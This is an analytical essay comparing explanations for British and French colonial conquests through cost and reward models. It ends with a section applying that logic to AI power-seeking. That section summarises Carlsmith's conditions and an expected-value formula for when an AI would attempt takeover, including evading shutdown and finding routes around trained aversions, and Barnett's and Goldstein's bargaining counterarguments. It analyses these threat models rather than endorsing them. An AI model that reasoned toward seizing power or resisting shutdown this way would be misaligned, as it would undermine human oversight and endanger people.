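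In March 1894 the Gold Coast government asked Prempeh to accept a British Resident (an official stationed at his court), refer disputes with outside peoples to the governor, and not attack those under British protection. In return, he and other Asante rulers would receive yearly payments as long as they behaved well. The envoy was told to say that Britain did not wish to force him, and to hint that a rival prince on the coast would probably sign. Prempeh gave no answer. By January 1895 British officials had decided on sterner measures, but the dry season was nearly over, so they waited. The difficulty of campaigning outside the dry season seems to have delayed them by about a year.

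The ultimatum of September 1895 cited interference with trade, the neglected road, human sacrifice and attacks on Britain's friends. It did not mention France or Germany, but a demand addressed to Prempeh was unlikely to mention them. The British government ordered the expedition on 9 November, after Prempeh missed the deadline for a reply.

The events that followed are the hardest to reconcile with the view that Britain wanted only informal control. Asante envoys in London signed a document accepting every term of the ultimatum, and Britain sent the army anyway. Officials suspected a delaying tactic, with some reason. One of the two princes leading the mission admitted that he had written its credentials himself, months after the date on them. But Prempeh's messengers met the advancing troops twice in January 1896, and the second time they said he would accept the British flag and pay the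 indemnity. The officers told them that he could negotiate only in Kumasi.

By then Britain had already spent most of what the expedition would cost, so entering Kumasi added little expense, as in the earlier example of an officer whose garrison is already in place. According to Reade, the policy was still to leave Prempeh as king if he submitted fully and paid. The 50,000 ounces were worth roughly £200,000, and his messengers had said that Asante was too poor to pay at once. After the occupation, British officials sent Prempeh into exile. The government's defence in 1897, recorded in Hansard, was that nobody could rely on his promise to pay. Britain had gone unpaid for more than twenty years, but it also chose to insist on a condition he was unlikely to meet.

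Reade summarised official papers for the War Office after the event, so his history probably presents Britain's patience in the best light. Its details are useful partly because some, such as the accepted ultimatum, are awkward for the government.

### Whether Asante had become cheaper to conquer

The expedition of 1895–96 cost less than Wolseley's. Its main units were 650 British infantrymen, 400 West Indian soldiers and 600 African constabulary. The planners asked for 10,000 carriers and had huts, a telegraph line and a bridge over the Prah built along the route. The force entered Kumasi on 17 January 1896 without a battle. Fever killed some of its members, including Prince Henry of Battenberg, Queen Victoria's son-in-law.

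*The Ashanti Expedition*, an 1896 newspaper report in Papers Past, puts the expedition's cost at £120,000. Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, later told the Commons that separately recorded war spending for the Gold Coast was £195,893 between 1895 and 1900, mostly for this expedition (Hansard, 1901). The expedition therefore cost between an eighth and a quarter of the £800,000 voted for Wolseley's war.

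Better weapons may have helped to prevent a fight. The Spectator's report of a debate in March 1896 attributes the lack of bloodshed to the size of the force, and in the Roman model defenders yield to a clearly superior army. But the force was smaller than Wolseley's. A smaller force was enough because Asante had lost many of its member states and Prempeh had already offered to submit. Wolseley's troops had attacked Bekwai on 1 February 1874, according to his despatch in The London Gazette, but in January 1896 the king of Bekwai asked for British protection and his people helped to clear the road to Kumasi.

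The first war therefore made the second one cheaper. Britain could probably have taken Kumasi at the 1896 price at almost any time in the later 1880s, since doing so required no new invention. The last change came when Prempeh rebuilt part of the kingdom and refused the Resident. His refusal better explains the timing, although Britain might have tolerated it if the expedition had been likely to cost another £800,000.

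The value of the territory is harder to judge. The Spectator's report describes Asante in 1896 as "potentially rich", but people had hoped much the same in 1874. A British businessman obtained rights to a gold mine at Obuasi in 1895, so interest in the country was probably growing, but the grievances in the ultimatum do not include gold.

### The rising of 1900

Britain had installed a Resident and, as Hansard (1901) records, demanded £12,500 a year from the Asante. In 1900 the governor, Sir Frederick Hodgson, demanded the Golden Stool, which the Asante regarded as the soul of their nation. They rose and besieged him in Kumasi. Chamberlain said the causes lay far deeper than this "trivial incident". He reported that 9 Europeans and 103 Africans on the British side had been killed, and that 5 Europeans and 31 Africans had died of disease (Hansard, 1900). Nobody had estimated how many Asante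 had died.

Chamberlain expected this war to cost about £400,000, roughly twice the higher figure for the 1896 expedition. Together the two sums came to nearly £600,000, about three-quarters of the sum voted for 1874. The newspaper report that gave the lower figure for the expedition had called Asante "a pretty good bargain", but much of the cost of conquest had only been postponed until after Britain tried to govern.

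Britain formally annexed Asante on 1 January 1902, after an expensive campaign. By then it had officials in Kumasi, and a retreat might have opened the country to France or Germany. Parliament had also lent the Gold Coast the money for the war, so people on the coast would pay at least part of the cost.

### Egypt and the Sudan

Britain did not plan to govern Egypt. In the 1870s British and French officials took charge of Egyptian finances to protect foreign lenders. The resentment this caused helped an army officer, Ahmed Urabi, lead a revolt in 1881. In Gallagher and Robinson's account, ministers in London wanted to secure the Suez Canal, protect the bondholders and keep France from intervening alone. Nearly all of them agreed to an expedition, but for different reasons.

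In July 1882 Parliament voted £2.3 million for the campaign, which ended up costing more. Wolseley, who had commanded in Asante, landed with more than 30,000 men. On 13 September he broke Urabi's army at Tel el-Kebir in about an hour, and 57 of his soldiers died there. Britain planned to restore the Khedive, Egypt's ruler, and leave. But the army had been the strongest force in Egyptian politics, and the Khedive had little authority without foreign help. The prime minister, William Gladstone, said, "We have done our Egyptian business and we are an Egyptian government." Gallagher and Robinson argue that the expedition had damaged Egyptian government so badly that only British force could hold it together.

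In the earlier numerical example, the value of informal control fell from 30 to 10 for reasons the government could not influence. In Egypt, the intervention itself helped to reduce that value. Britain defeated the local ruler easily, but doing so made it harder to leave. Ministers might have refused to send the army in 1882 if they had known it would have to stay, and still have been consistent in keeping it there once it had arrived.

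The British may have been less eager to leave Egypt than they claimed. They had acquired a strong position beside the canal and could have tried harder to rebuild an independent government. But in 1887 they signed an agreement with the Ottoman sultan, Egypt's nominal sovereign, to withdraw within three years, with a right to return. France and Russia objected, and the sultan did not ratify it. British officials kept running much of the government behind the Khedive, and Britain declared a protectorate only in 1914. Egypt falls between this report's two categories because Britain governed it without claiming sovereignty.

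The occupation of Egypt drew Britain into the Sudan, where the Mahdi, a religious leader, had raised a revolt against Egyptian rule. Gladstone's government told Egypt to give up the country and sent General Gordon to arrange the evacuation. When the Mahdi's forces trapped him in Khartoum, Wolseley took some 9,000 British soldiers up the Nile to rescue him. The advance party arrived in January 1885, two days after the city had fallen and Gordon had died. In April the government asked Parliament for £4.5 million for operations in the Sudan, and soon afterwards pulled back. Several hundred men had died. The campaign was not a failed annexation, since the government had wanted to be out of the Sudan from the beginning.

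In March 1896, less than two weeks after the battle of Adwa, Lord Salisbury's government ordered an advance into the northern Sudan. The stated aim was to take pressure off the Italians, whose garrison at Kassala was facing the Mahdi's successor. Cholera killed several hundred of General Kitchener's force that year, but his army continued south over the next two years and met the main Mahdist army at Omdurman on 2 September 1898. Kitchener had about 26,000 men, roughly a third of them British. His army lost forty-eight men in the battle, and its guns killed more than 10,000 Sudanese. The campaign cost about £2.4 million, around half of it for railways, and Egypt paid most of it. In 1899 Britain set up a joint Anglo-Egyptian government that British officials controlled.

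The Sudan is the best case for the argument that falling costs led to annexation. Britain won a complete victory for much less than it had spent on its earlier failure, and Salisbury had wanted to keep other powers out of the Nile valley for some years. But railways were not new in 1896, since the British had begun one inland from the Red Sea port of Suakin in 1885 and abandoned it. The larger saving came from occupying Egypt, which let Britain retrain the Egyptian army and draw on the Egyptian treasury. Britain also had a stronger reason to act because a French expedition was on its way to the upper Nile. And by 1898 the British government wanted the Sudan, which an earlier government had tried to give up in 1884.

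### Northern Nigeria

Britain claimed Northern Nigeria before conquering it. It agreed on a boundary with France in 1898 and proclaimed a protectorate in January 1900, when most of the Muslim emirates there still governed themselves. Frederick Lugard, the high commissioner, then began to enforce the claim. In early 1903 a force of about 700 African soldiers with British officers took Kano and Sokoto, with very few deaths on its own side. The soldiers came from the West African Frontier Force, which had cost about £180,000 a year since the late 1890s, by Chamberlain's figures.

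Lugard pointed to the emir of Kano's hostility and to the killing of a British official the previous year. The Colonial Office would have preferred to wait, and Lugard had made most of his preparations before it agreed. Cheap conquest explains his decision rather well, because he had the troops, he expected to win, and London was unlikely to hand Kano back. But it doesn't explain why Britain had claimed the area or raised the Frontier Force in 1897, which it did largely because French expeditions were moving into the same territory.

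### The campaigns compared

| Campaign | Invading force | Cost | Deaths in the invading force | Recorded reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abyssinia, 1868 | 13,000 | £8.8 million | 2 in battle, several hundred in all | Free hostages | Withdrawal |
| Asante, 1873–74 | 2,500 British, plus West Indian and African troops | £800,000 voted | About 70 British | Repel an invasion | Treaty and withdrawal |
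| Egypt, 1882 | Over 30,000 | £2.3 million voted at first | 57 in the main battle | Restore the Khedive, secure the canal | Long occupation |
| Sudan, 1884–85 | 9,000 on the Nile | £4.5 million requested | Several hundred | Rescue Gordon | Withdrawal |
| Asante, 1895–96 | About 1,650, plus local levies | £120,000 to £196,000 | None in battle, some from fever | Broken treaty, threats to trade | Protectorate |
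| Ethiopia, 1896 | About 17,700 | 140 million lire | About 6,000 | Enforce a disputed treaty | Italian defeat |
| Sudan, 1896–98 | About 26,000 at Omdurman | £2.4 million | 48 at Omdurman, several hundred from cholera | Help Italy, hold the Nile | Anglo-Egyptian rule |
| Asante, 1900–02 | Mostly African soldiers | About £400,000 | 148 | Put down a rising | Annexation |
| Northern Nigeria, 1900–03 | About 700 at Kano and Sokoto | About £180,000 a year for the Frontier Force | Very few | Enforce an existing claim | Conquest of the emirates |

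The Sudan in 1896–98 and Northern Nigeria best fit the explanation that conquest became cheaper, although France also posed a threat in both. Italy's defeat fits too, because the high cost of conquest stopped a government that wanted territory. The failure of informal control better explains Egypt and the occupation of Asante in 1896. Abyssinia in 1868, Asante in 1874 and the Sudan in 1885 fit neither explanation well, because the British government entered each war for a limited purpose and showed little wish to rule the territory afterwards. The annexation of Asante in 1902 is an odd case because the cost had just risen and Britain already controlled the territory.

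The amount spent on a campaign is a poor predictor of its result. Britain left Abyssinia after spending £8.8 million and left Asante after spending less than a tenth of that, but it stayed in Egypt after a war that also cost millions. It seems to have mattered more whether Britain was already governing nearby and whether it could find a local ruler to work with.

Nine campaigns are too few to settle much, and they were not independent. Wolseley commanded three of them. The Spectator reported that in 1873, during the Asante war, a minister defending the government's record mentioned the £9 million Abyssinian bill it had inherited, so politicians remembered what the last expedition had cost. Adwa helped bring about the advance into the Sudan within days. When governments learn from earlier wars, their later decisions may reflect changes in the expected cost of a campaign as much as changes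 in the actual cost.

The table also omits every territory that nobody attacked. Some may have been places that a government wanted but thought too expensive to conquer, which would be among the best evidence for the cost-lowering explanation. Others would have been cheap to take but did not interest anyone, which would count against it. A fair test would need a list of the places each power could have attacked each year, with an estimate of what officials expected each conquest to cost.

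## Whether the rewards of annexation rose as well

As in the earlier models, annexation can become profitable without any fall in costs if the territory becomes more valuable. The best evidence on whether West Africa became more valuable comes from trade records. *An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble?* (Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer 2018) found that West Africa's exports gained value relative to its imports for fifty years before the Berlin Conference, then lost value for the next fifty.

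### Fifty years of rising prices

For the years before 1830, Frankema and colleagues relied mostly on handwritten British customs records and French import statistics. For later years they could use French customs tables and the Blue Books, the yearly statistical returns of British colonies. Their dataset runs to 1939 and covers more than fifty products and, from 1830 onwards, nineteen areas of sub-Saharan Africa. It leaves out overland trade within Africa.

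They wanted the prices that sellers received at African ports, because European price lists omitted some African products and covered different qualities of others. Port prices were available from 1830. For earlier years they extrapolated from American wholesale prices, and they filled later gaps with British prices.

Frankema and colleagues used these prices to calculate the terms of trade, the ratio of a region's export prices to its import prices. If a barrel of palm oil buys ten yards of cloth one year and twenty yards some years later, the seller's terms of trade have doubled. They weighted each export by its share of trade and revised the shares about every twenty years. For import prices, they used one index of British export prices, which they checked against French prices and the prices of British goods landed in Africa.

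West Africa's terms of trade rose a little until the mid-1830s and then climbed until the mid-1880s. Frankema and colleagues write that they doubled between 1835 and 1885, but also give a growth rate of 1.9 percent a year, which would multiply them by about 2.6 over fifty years. For 1808 to 1884, their preferred estimate is 1.65 percent a year. That estimate depends little on how often they revise the weights, ranging from 1.51 to 1.87 percent for intervals between two and fifty years.

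European industry caused most of this. Factories used palm oil to make soap and grease machines, gum as an adhesive, and groundnuts for vegetable oil. They also made cloth and hardware more cheaply, and falling transport costs raised the price a seller could get on the African coast.

Africans also exported more. Between 1853 and 1885 the quantity of imports their exports could buy more than quadrupled, growing by 4.65 percent a year in the areas trading with Britain and 4.96 percent in those trading with France. Better prices account for about a third of the growth in the British areas and 55 percent in the French ones.

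West Africa's terms of trade fell after 1885, and by 1939 they had lost all their gains since the early nineteenth century. The region's exports still bought more imports each decade, but only because farmers and mines shipped much larger quantities, often on railways that colonial governments had built.

### Boom or slump

Historians had mostly believed that the partition came during a commercial slump. A. G. Hopkins argued in 1973 that West Africa's terms of trade turned down after the 1860s. He thought lost revenue fed conflicts such as the Yoruba wars and led to new tolls, which prompted European governments to intervene. David Eltis and Lawrence Jennings also thought there had probably been a sharp reversal in the last third of the nineteenth century, although their own series stopped in 1853. They had compared volumes of imports and exports, valued at prices from the late seventeenth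 century.

Hopkins had mainly looked at palm oil, whose relative price did fall. The relative prices of gum and groundnuts, the main exports of the Senegambia (the region around the Senegal and Gambia rivers), kept rising until the mid-1880s, apart from a short collapse in 1877. Adding them to the index moves the peak to about the time of the Berlin Conference. Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer call this timing coincidental in an earlier version of the study, *An Economic Rationale for the African Scramble* (2015).

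Hopkins could therefore still be right about the places he studied. Palm oil mattered most in what is now southern Nigeria, where Britain was the main buyer, so British merchants may have faced a slump while French merchants enjoyed a boom. The historians Ade Ajayi and Ralph Austen objected that overseas trade was too small a part of the Yoruba economy to have caused the Yoruba wars, an objection that would hold whether prices were rising or falling.

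The boom also ended too early to explain much of the partition. The powers claimed most of the interior after 1887, as Paine and colleagues' maps showed, while West Africa's terms of trade were falling. Rising prices could have encouraged the French advance of 1879 and the coastal claims of 1884. Rewards could have driven annexation in the 1890s only if governments expected prices to recover, or hoped railways would bring out enough extra produce to make up for the lower prices.

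The boom was also so gradual that it does not easily explain the timing of annexation. In trade with England, the terms of trade had already risen by about three-quarters between the early 1830s and the early 1850s. A slow rise could still have set off a sudden rush, as in the earlier model with a single fixed cost, but explaining the date would require an estimate of the threshold.

### Why France had more to gain

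Frankema and colleagues think the trade figures help explain why France moved inland first. They compare West Africa's share of exports from each country's colonies, excluding self-governing British settlements such as Canada and Australia.

| West Africa's share of colonial exports | 1860s | 1870s | 1880s | 1890s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British possessions | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| French possessions | 13.0% | 9.4% | 15.4% | 7.6% |

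India and Ceylon accounted for about 70 percent of the British total before 1890. A minister in London could regard West Africa as a very small part of the empire's trade, while for a minister in Paris it was one of the larger parts of the French empire's trade. This is consistent with the British record, in which officials were ready to let others govern the west coast.

But Frankema and colleagues describe the French share as growing, and it was lower in the 1870s, when Paris was preparing its advance, than in the 1860s. These are also shares of colonial trade, which was a modest part of France's total trade, so the region could matter a great deal to the colonial ministry and to merchants in Bordeaux without mattering much to the French economy.

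French spending followed trade to some extent. In the 1850s France rebuilt its fort at Podor and built another at Médine to break Moorish control of the gum trade. It built three more in the 1860s as groundnut exports grew, and cut back its posts farther south, where trade was doing less well. Of the evidence in the study, the forts come closest to showing that officials responded to commerce. But they protected existing trade, and we cannot infer from them that Paris would pay to conquer the interior.

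The conquest then damaged the trade. Exports from French West Africa fell much more during the scramble than exports from British West Africa, mainly because volumes dropped, and Frankema and colleagues connect this with the longer and harder fighting in the French territories. If France wanted groundnuts, it might have done better for some years by leaving the region alone. It may have accepted the loss for later gains, or it may have cared about other things, such as prestige after its defeat by Prussia in 1871.

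### What the prices leave open

Frankema and colleagues agree that weapons, medicine and transport were making conquest cheaper, and argue that rising trade revenues also narrowed the gap between cost and benefit by increasing the benefit. They don't claim that trade explains the partition by itself. They ask whether France would have built a railway inland if West Africa had mattered as little to France as it did to Britain, and whether the advance would have found political support without the price boom, but call both questions "impossible to test in a formal way".

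They also don't show that any minister or officer acted on these prices. Their index uses prices at African ports, while a minister in London would have been more likely to see London prices. Palm oil prices in the two places were only loosely correlated from year to year (0.36), although they moved together over the long run. Merchants on the coast knew the local prices well and lobbied for expansion, but they had been doing that for decades. The French decision rested partly on its supporters' enormously exaggerated expectations of rich markets and gold in the states of the western Sudan. Rising groundnut prices may plausibly have made these expectations easier to believe, but showing this would require evidence from letters and debates.

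A more basic problem with explaining annexation by a trade boom is that the boom increased what France could earn by trading with the interior as well as by ruling it. A boom favours annexation only if it adds more to the value of ruling than to the value of trading. In the earlier example, ruling a territory was worth 100 a year and peaceful trade 60, so annexation paid at any cost below 40. If a boom adds 30 to each, ruling is worth 130 and trade 90, and the threshold is still 40. If it raises each by half, they are worth 150 and 90, and the threshold rises to 60.

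The rewards of annexation may also have risen. Much of the produce that Europeans hoped to buy lay far from navigable water, so they needed railways, and railway investors wanted secure land rights that a colonial government could give them. Better terms of trade also meant that African sellers received more cloth for each ton of groundnuts. Some of this gain cost Europeans nothing, since cheaper shipping could raise the price on the African coast without raising it in Marseille. But the gain left Africans with more income, which a colonial government could tax. The trade figures do not measure what colonial rule might have added in either of these ways.

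Other regions suggest that a boom in the terms of trade is not enough to cause annexation. Latin America's terms of trade rose until 1895 without setting off a European partition. Egypt's rose by 4.3 percent a year from 1803 to 1865, far faster than West Africa's, and then fell. Britain invaded only in 1882, when Egypt was in debt and its government was losing control. This fits Hopkins's account, in which a slump undermines informal control, better than one in which rising prices attract conquerors. East Africa had little commodity trade apart from ivory before 1900, yet Britain and Germany divided most of the region between them.

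### What stayed constant

If France advanced in 1879 because groundnuts had become more valuable, its motive was constant only in the weak sense discussed earlier. France wanted wealth throughout, but how much it wanted that particular land would have depended on groundnut prices.

The test for a latent motive to rule the interior is whether France would have marched inland in 1835, for the rewards that year's prices offered, if conquest had been as cheap as it was in 1880. If so, the cost of conquest had held it back. If France would have marched only for the rewards offered by 1880 prices, the rise in rewards was necessary too. If those later rewards would have been enough even at the 1835 cost of conquest, cheaper conquest was unnecessary.

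The evidence doesn't quite settle which of these is true. Louis Faidherbe, the governor of Senegal, planned in the 1850s to link Senegal and Algeria with the cities of the Niger. By then the terms of trade had already improved a good deal, so his plans are weak evidence of what anyone wanted in 1835. France put them aside in the mid-1860s while fighting in Mexico and Indochina, so it was evidently willing to pay for distant conquests but ranked West Africa below the others.

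### Stronger states that annexed less

Technology and trade changed together during the partition, so the effects of costs and rewards are hard to separate. The twentieth century is a better test because the great powers gave up their colonies while their armies were still improving.

*Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025) reproduces the political scientist Mark Zacher's count of wars over territory since 1648. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

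| Period | Territorial wars | Wars that redistributed territory | Share | Redistributions per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% | 2.3 |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 1.9 |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% | 5.7 |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 2.2 |

After 1945, territory changed hands in far fewer of these wars than before. The number of changes per decade was about the same as in the nineteenth century, but there were several times as many states by 2000, so each was much less likely to lose land. The count covers only wars between states, which probably excludes most of the conquest of Africa. Including that conquest would make the later decline look larger.

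Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, finds that attempts to conquer entire states became rare, but attempts to seize parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, find that the material value of the land mostly fails to explain these seizures. They suggest that the seizures often happen because officers can advance their careers by being seen to take territory. The French and British officers who advanced without orders in Africa had similar incentives.

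### Productivity and the price of a soldier

A common explanation for the decline of conquest is that modern wealth lies in skills and business networks, which a conqueror can't easily seize. This fits oil poorly, because an invader can pump it out of the ground. In *Crude Calculations*, Coe and Markowitz (2021) argue that existing theories cannot explain why powerful countries no longer conquer states whose wealth is easy to extract, and they look for the answer in the conqueror's own economy.

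In their theory, higher productivity makes conquest less profitable by raising the opportunity cost of sending people abroad, as in the earlier model of a country that divides its people between working and fighting. But it also makes conquest more profitable, because a more productive country can equip its soldiers better and so should need fewer of them. For productivity to explain the decline of conquest, the opportunity cost must have grown faster than the savings from needing fewer soldiers.

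Suppose a poor country needs 100,000 soldiers to take and hold an oilfield, and each would otherwise have produced goods worth $5,000 a year. The conquest costs it $500 million a year in lost output. A country ten times as productive loses $50,000 a year per soldier, so the conquest costs it less only if it needs fewer than 10,000 soldiers. Better weapons might make that possible in a battle, but are less likely to in an occupation, where soldiers have to guard pipelines and patrol towns.

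The theory fits the United States and western Europe since 1945 quite well. It also fits Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in 1990, when a much poorer state took an oil-rich neighbour. The late nineteenth century is harder to explain, because the most productive countries in the world were then annexing the most territory. Their advantage in weapons may have been large enough to outweigh the opportunity cost. Britain and France also avoided much of that cost by recruiting Africans. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is hard to explain too, since Russia is far richer per head than Britain was in 1890. The Russian government may have wanted the territory for reasons that had little to do with profit.

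### A norm against conquest

The main rival explanation is that states came to regard conquest as illegitimate. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, attributes the sudden drop in conquest after the Second World War to this norm, which the American president Woodrow Wilson had helped to establish a generation earlier. Fazal points out that Wilson could defend other countries' borders more easily because the United States had finished expanding across the continent and no longer had clear ambitions for more land. So the norm may partly have followed a change in what powerful states wanted, as well as causing one.

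Goettlich argues that an older form of the norm already applied during the partition. Between 1815 and 1914, European states took no territory by force from one another's formally established colonies. In the data he uses, colonial competition caused 4 of the 29 wars between Europeans in the century before 1815 and none of the 18 from 1815 to 1914. In his account, Europeans respected each other's colonial borders because they recognised each other as civilised, a status they denied to the people they were conquering.

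Some European colonies were weakly defended, which bears on the cost-lowering explanation. Britain could probably have taken Mozambique's ports from Portugal more easily than it took the Sudan. In 1890 it threatened Portugal over land that both countries claimed, but it left Portugal's established colonies alone. Local military strength is therefore a weak predictor of which territories Britain would attack.

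This may have been restraint, or it may have been fear of a European war. Goettlich examines two occasions when colonial rivals nearly fought. In 1885 Russian troops defeated an Afghan force at Panjdeh, in Afghanistan, whose foreign relations Britain controlled. A joint commission was already drawing the border and continued through the crisis. Russia kept Panjdeh and gave up other land in exchange. In 1898 a small French expedition under Jean-Baptiste Marchand reached Fashoda on the upper Nile shortly before Kitchener's army. Britain claimed the area by right of conquest from the Mahdists, and both governments argued at length that they had not entered each other's territory.

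Goettlich reads the legal arguments as evidence that neither government thought it could lawfully conquer land from the other. That is reasonable, but Britain was also much stronger on the Nile and refused to negotiate until Marchand left, which he did. Goettlich also accepts that there would probably have been some conquest between colonies if the colonial rivals had gone to war for another reason. Respect for borders and fear of war both favoured peace, and two crises that nearly led to war are too few to show how much each contributed.

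### What remains of an explanation from cost

If Coe and Markowitz are right, a theory in which only cost matters could still hold if it counted lost output as part of the cost. Conquest would then have become more expensive for rich countries even as their armies improved. But the theory would also have to count lost output in the 1880s, when European productivity was rising too.

The norm against annexation is harder to classify, because it may deter leaders or it may have changed what they want. Leaders may avoid annexation because they expect sanctions, hostile alliances or a war like the one that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. In that case, annexation should return if other states stop enforcing the norm. But leaders may also have stopped thinking of other countries' land as something to take, and then cheaper conquest would not by itself bring annexation back.

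The American occupation of Iraq shows how hard these are to tell apart. The United States overthrew the Iraqi government in 2003 and kept troops there for more than eight years without annexing any territory. It had already paid for the conquest by the time Baghdad fell, so that expense cannot explain why it did not keep the oilfields. Iraqi resistance would have made them expensive to hold, and other governments would have objected. Fazal gives a simpler explanation, that the United States wanted a different government in Iraq and did not want its land.

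## Arguments on whether AI systems would seek power once it became cheap

The United States conquered Iraq without annexing it, and it is hard to say whether cost or a lack of interest in the land held it back. It is similarly hard to tell whether an AI system that never tries to seize power has goals that power would serve but expects to fail, or has no use for power.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith argued that companies will have strong incentives to build capable AI systems that plan, and that systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy will be much easier to build than safe ones. He argued that some of these flawed systems would seek power over people, perhaps enough to disempower humanity. He put the chance of such an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and raised his estimate to more than 10 percent in 2022.

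People also find power useful, yet few pursue it very far. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how much effort it takes. Most people don't try to build a billion-dollar company, because the likely return is too low for the effort, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

This applies the cost-lowering explanation to one person, whose wish for money stays the same while the effort required falls. But collecting the cheque is safe and harms nobody. If the cheque belonged to a neighbour, many people would leave it alone however short the walk.

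### What an AI system would need first

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith sets out what has to be true before an AI system would rationally attempt a takeover. Four of his conditions concern planning:

- The system can search for plans, compare them and carry them out.
- Planning drives its behaviour in the case at hand. A language model may be able to write a good plan without choosing its own words by predicting their consequences.
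- It is consistent enough to finish what it starts, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day.
- Its search includes plans for taking over. Someone sent to fetch coffee doesn't consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it.

The system also has to care about bringing about some outcome in the world, and to care over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and the power to be useful. A system that only cares about delivering coffee within five minutes has no use for a plan that takes a month.

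Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because an assistant that can run a company has to plan and get results. He is less sure about the time horizon. Training a system to make money over the next year may lead it to care about the next year, whereas people making older arguments often assumed it would care about the entire future of the universe.

A system that fails these conditions may have no latent motive for takeover. Failure is less reassuring when the system would choose takeover but has never thought of it. Carlsmith compares such a system to a person who feels no guilt but has overlooked how profitable it would be to rob an elderly neighbour. The system could change its behaviour as soon as somebody mentioned the idea, even if its goals were the same and power were no easier to gain.

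### When an attempt would pay

If a system meets the conditions, Carlsmith thinks its choice depends on five factors:

- how much it values its best peaceful alternative;
- how much it values having taken over;
- how much it dislikes the acts needed to get there;
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed;
- how much it dislikes trying and failing.

With invented numbers, one can work out how these combine. Let T be the value of having taken over, I the cost to the AI of the necessary acts when it succeeds, F the value of failing, B the value of the best peaceful alternative and p the chance of success. The AI attempts takeover when

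p(T − I) + (1 − p)F > B,

which means that p has to exceed (B − F) / (T − I − F).

Suppose takeover is worth 100, failure −50 and the peaceful alternative 60, and the AI doesn't mind the necessary acts. It attempts a takeover if its chance of success is above 110/150, or 73 percent. If its dislike of the acts lowers the value of success to 80, the threshold rises to 110/130, or 85 percent. If the peaceful alternative is then also worth 80, no chance of success is high enough, because even certain success would be no better than the alternative.

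| Case | Takeover | Cost of the acts | Peaceful alternative | Failure | Attempts takeover above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 100 | 0 | 60 | −50 | 73% |
| Dislikes the acts | 100 | 20 | 60 | −50 | 85% |
| Dislikes the acts, better alternative | 100 | 20 | 80 | −50 | Never |
| Gains almost nothing from power | 61 | 0 | 60 | −50 | 99% |
| Has almost nothing to lose | 100 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5% |

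As takeover gets easier and p approaches 1, the value of failing stops mattering, and the choice depends only on whether T − I is greater than B. Making takeover easier would therefore lead AIs with some goals to attempt it, but never AIs with other goals. An AI's good behaviour when its chance of success is 50 percent doesn't show which kind of goal it has. The first four systems in the table would all behave well at 50 percent.

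The fourth row resembles an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so it can keep checking that it has made one. Carlsmith points out that this makes sense only if takeover involves almost no effort or risk. Even a 1 percent chance that people would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip makes the plan look much less appealing.

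In Carlsmith's reconstruction, the classic argument for AI takeover depends heavily on the premise that some AI systems will be able to take over very easily, with near-certain success and by many different methods. Having many methods can reduce I as well as raise p. For example, if training has given an AI a strong aversion to lying, and the only route to power requires lying, the aversion may stop the AI. If there are a hundred routes, the AI may find one that doesn't count as lying by its own definition. In the third row, such a route would reduce I from 20 to 0, and the AI would attempt takeover if p were above 87 percent. So "never" in the table applies only to the routes open to the AI at the time.

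The value of having taken over also depends on what is left to control. Carlsmith imagines someone who would happily accept a flourishing kingdom but could take it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An AI that needs help from other AIs with different goals would have to share what it gained with them. If sharing reduced T in the basic case from 100 to 70, the threshold would rise from 73 to 92 percent.

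Carlsmith admits that his 2021 report paid too little attention to such trade-offs. Under the newer framework, there is no simple argument that AI systems would try to take over if they could not do so easily. He still finds the situation extremely frightening if they could.

### Whether trade would remain the better option

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI company, doubts that AI systems would seize power just because takeover became easy. He expects AI systems with goals of their own to seek legal rights, sell their labour and buy what they want, much as he would expect genetically engineered people to work within existing institutions even if they were cleverer than everyone else. He also thinks no single AI is likely to become strong enough to overthrow governments by surprise.

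In the discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Barnett argued that war is wasteful and risky and that many others, including AI systems with different goals, would resist. Another commenter replied that these are reasons why takeover might not be easy, so Carlsmith's premise already covers them. Barnett answered that takeover could be easy and still be a mistake, because the gain over compromise may shrink as takeover gets easier, so even small losses from fighting could outweigh it.

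In the basic case, a takeover attempt with a 70 percent chance of success is worth 55, so the AI prefers the peaceful alternative, which is worth 60. If the AI becomes more capable and its chance of success rises to 95 percent, an attempt is worth 92.5. The AI will then attempt takeover if peaceful trade is still worth only 60, but not if its new abilities also raise the value of trade to 95. Barnett's objection therefore depends on how quickly peaceful opportunities improve, which depends partly on whether the law lets AI systems own anything.

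In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein gives a related reason to expect peace, based on a model of bargaining before wars. War uses up and destroys resources, so there is usually some way to divide them that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose an AI has a 70 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of everything. By fighting, the AI can expect 63 percent of the original total and humans can expect 27 percent, so both do better under any deal that gives the AI between 63 and 73 percent. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95 percent, a deal is still possible, but it has to give the AI at least 85.5 percent, which leaves humans at most 14.5 percent. If war destroyed nothing, no deal would be better for both sides than fighting.

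Bargaining can also break down. Goldstein considers cases where the sides have poor information and may disagree about who would win, and cases where power is shifting, which makes it hard for the side growing stronger to promise that it will keep a deal later.

One commenter replied to Barnett that the peaceful alternative may be worth close to nothing to an AI whose values barely overlap with ours. The commenter also doubted that humans could credibly commit to sharing the future with an AI in return for its cooperation. An AI that expects people to modify it or shut it down as soon as it pursues its real goal would lose almost nothing by trying to seize power and failing. The last row of the table shows this case, in which a 5 percent chance of success is enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

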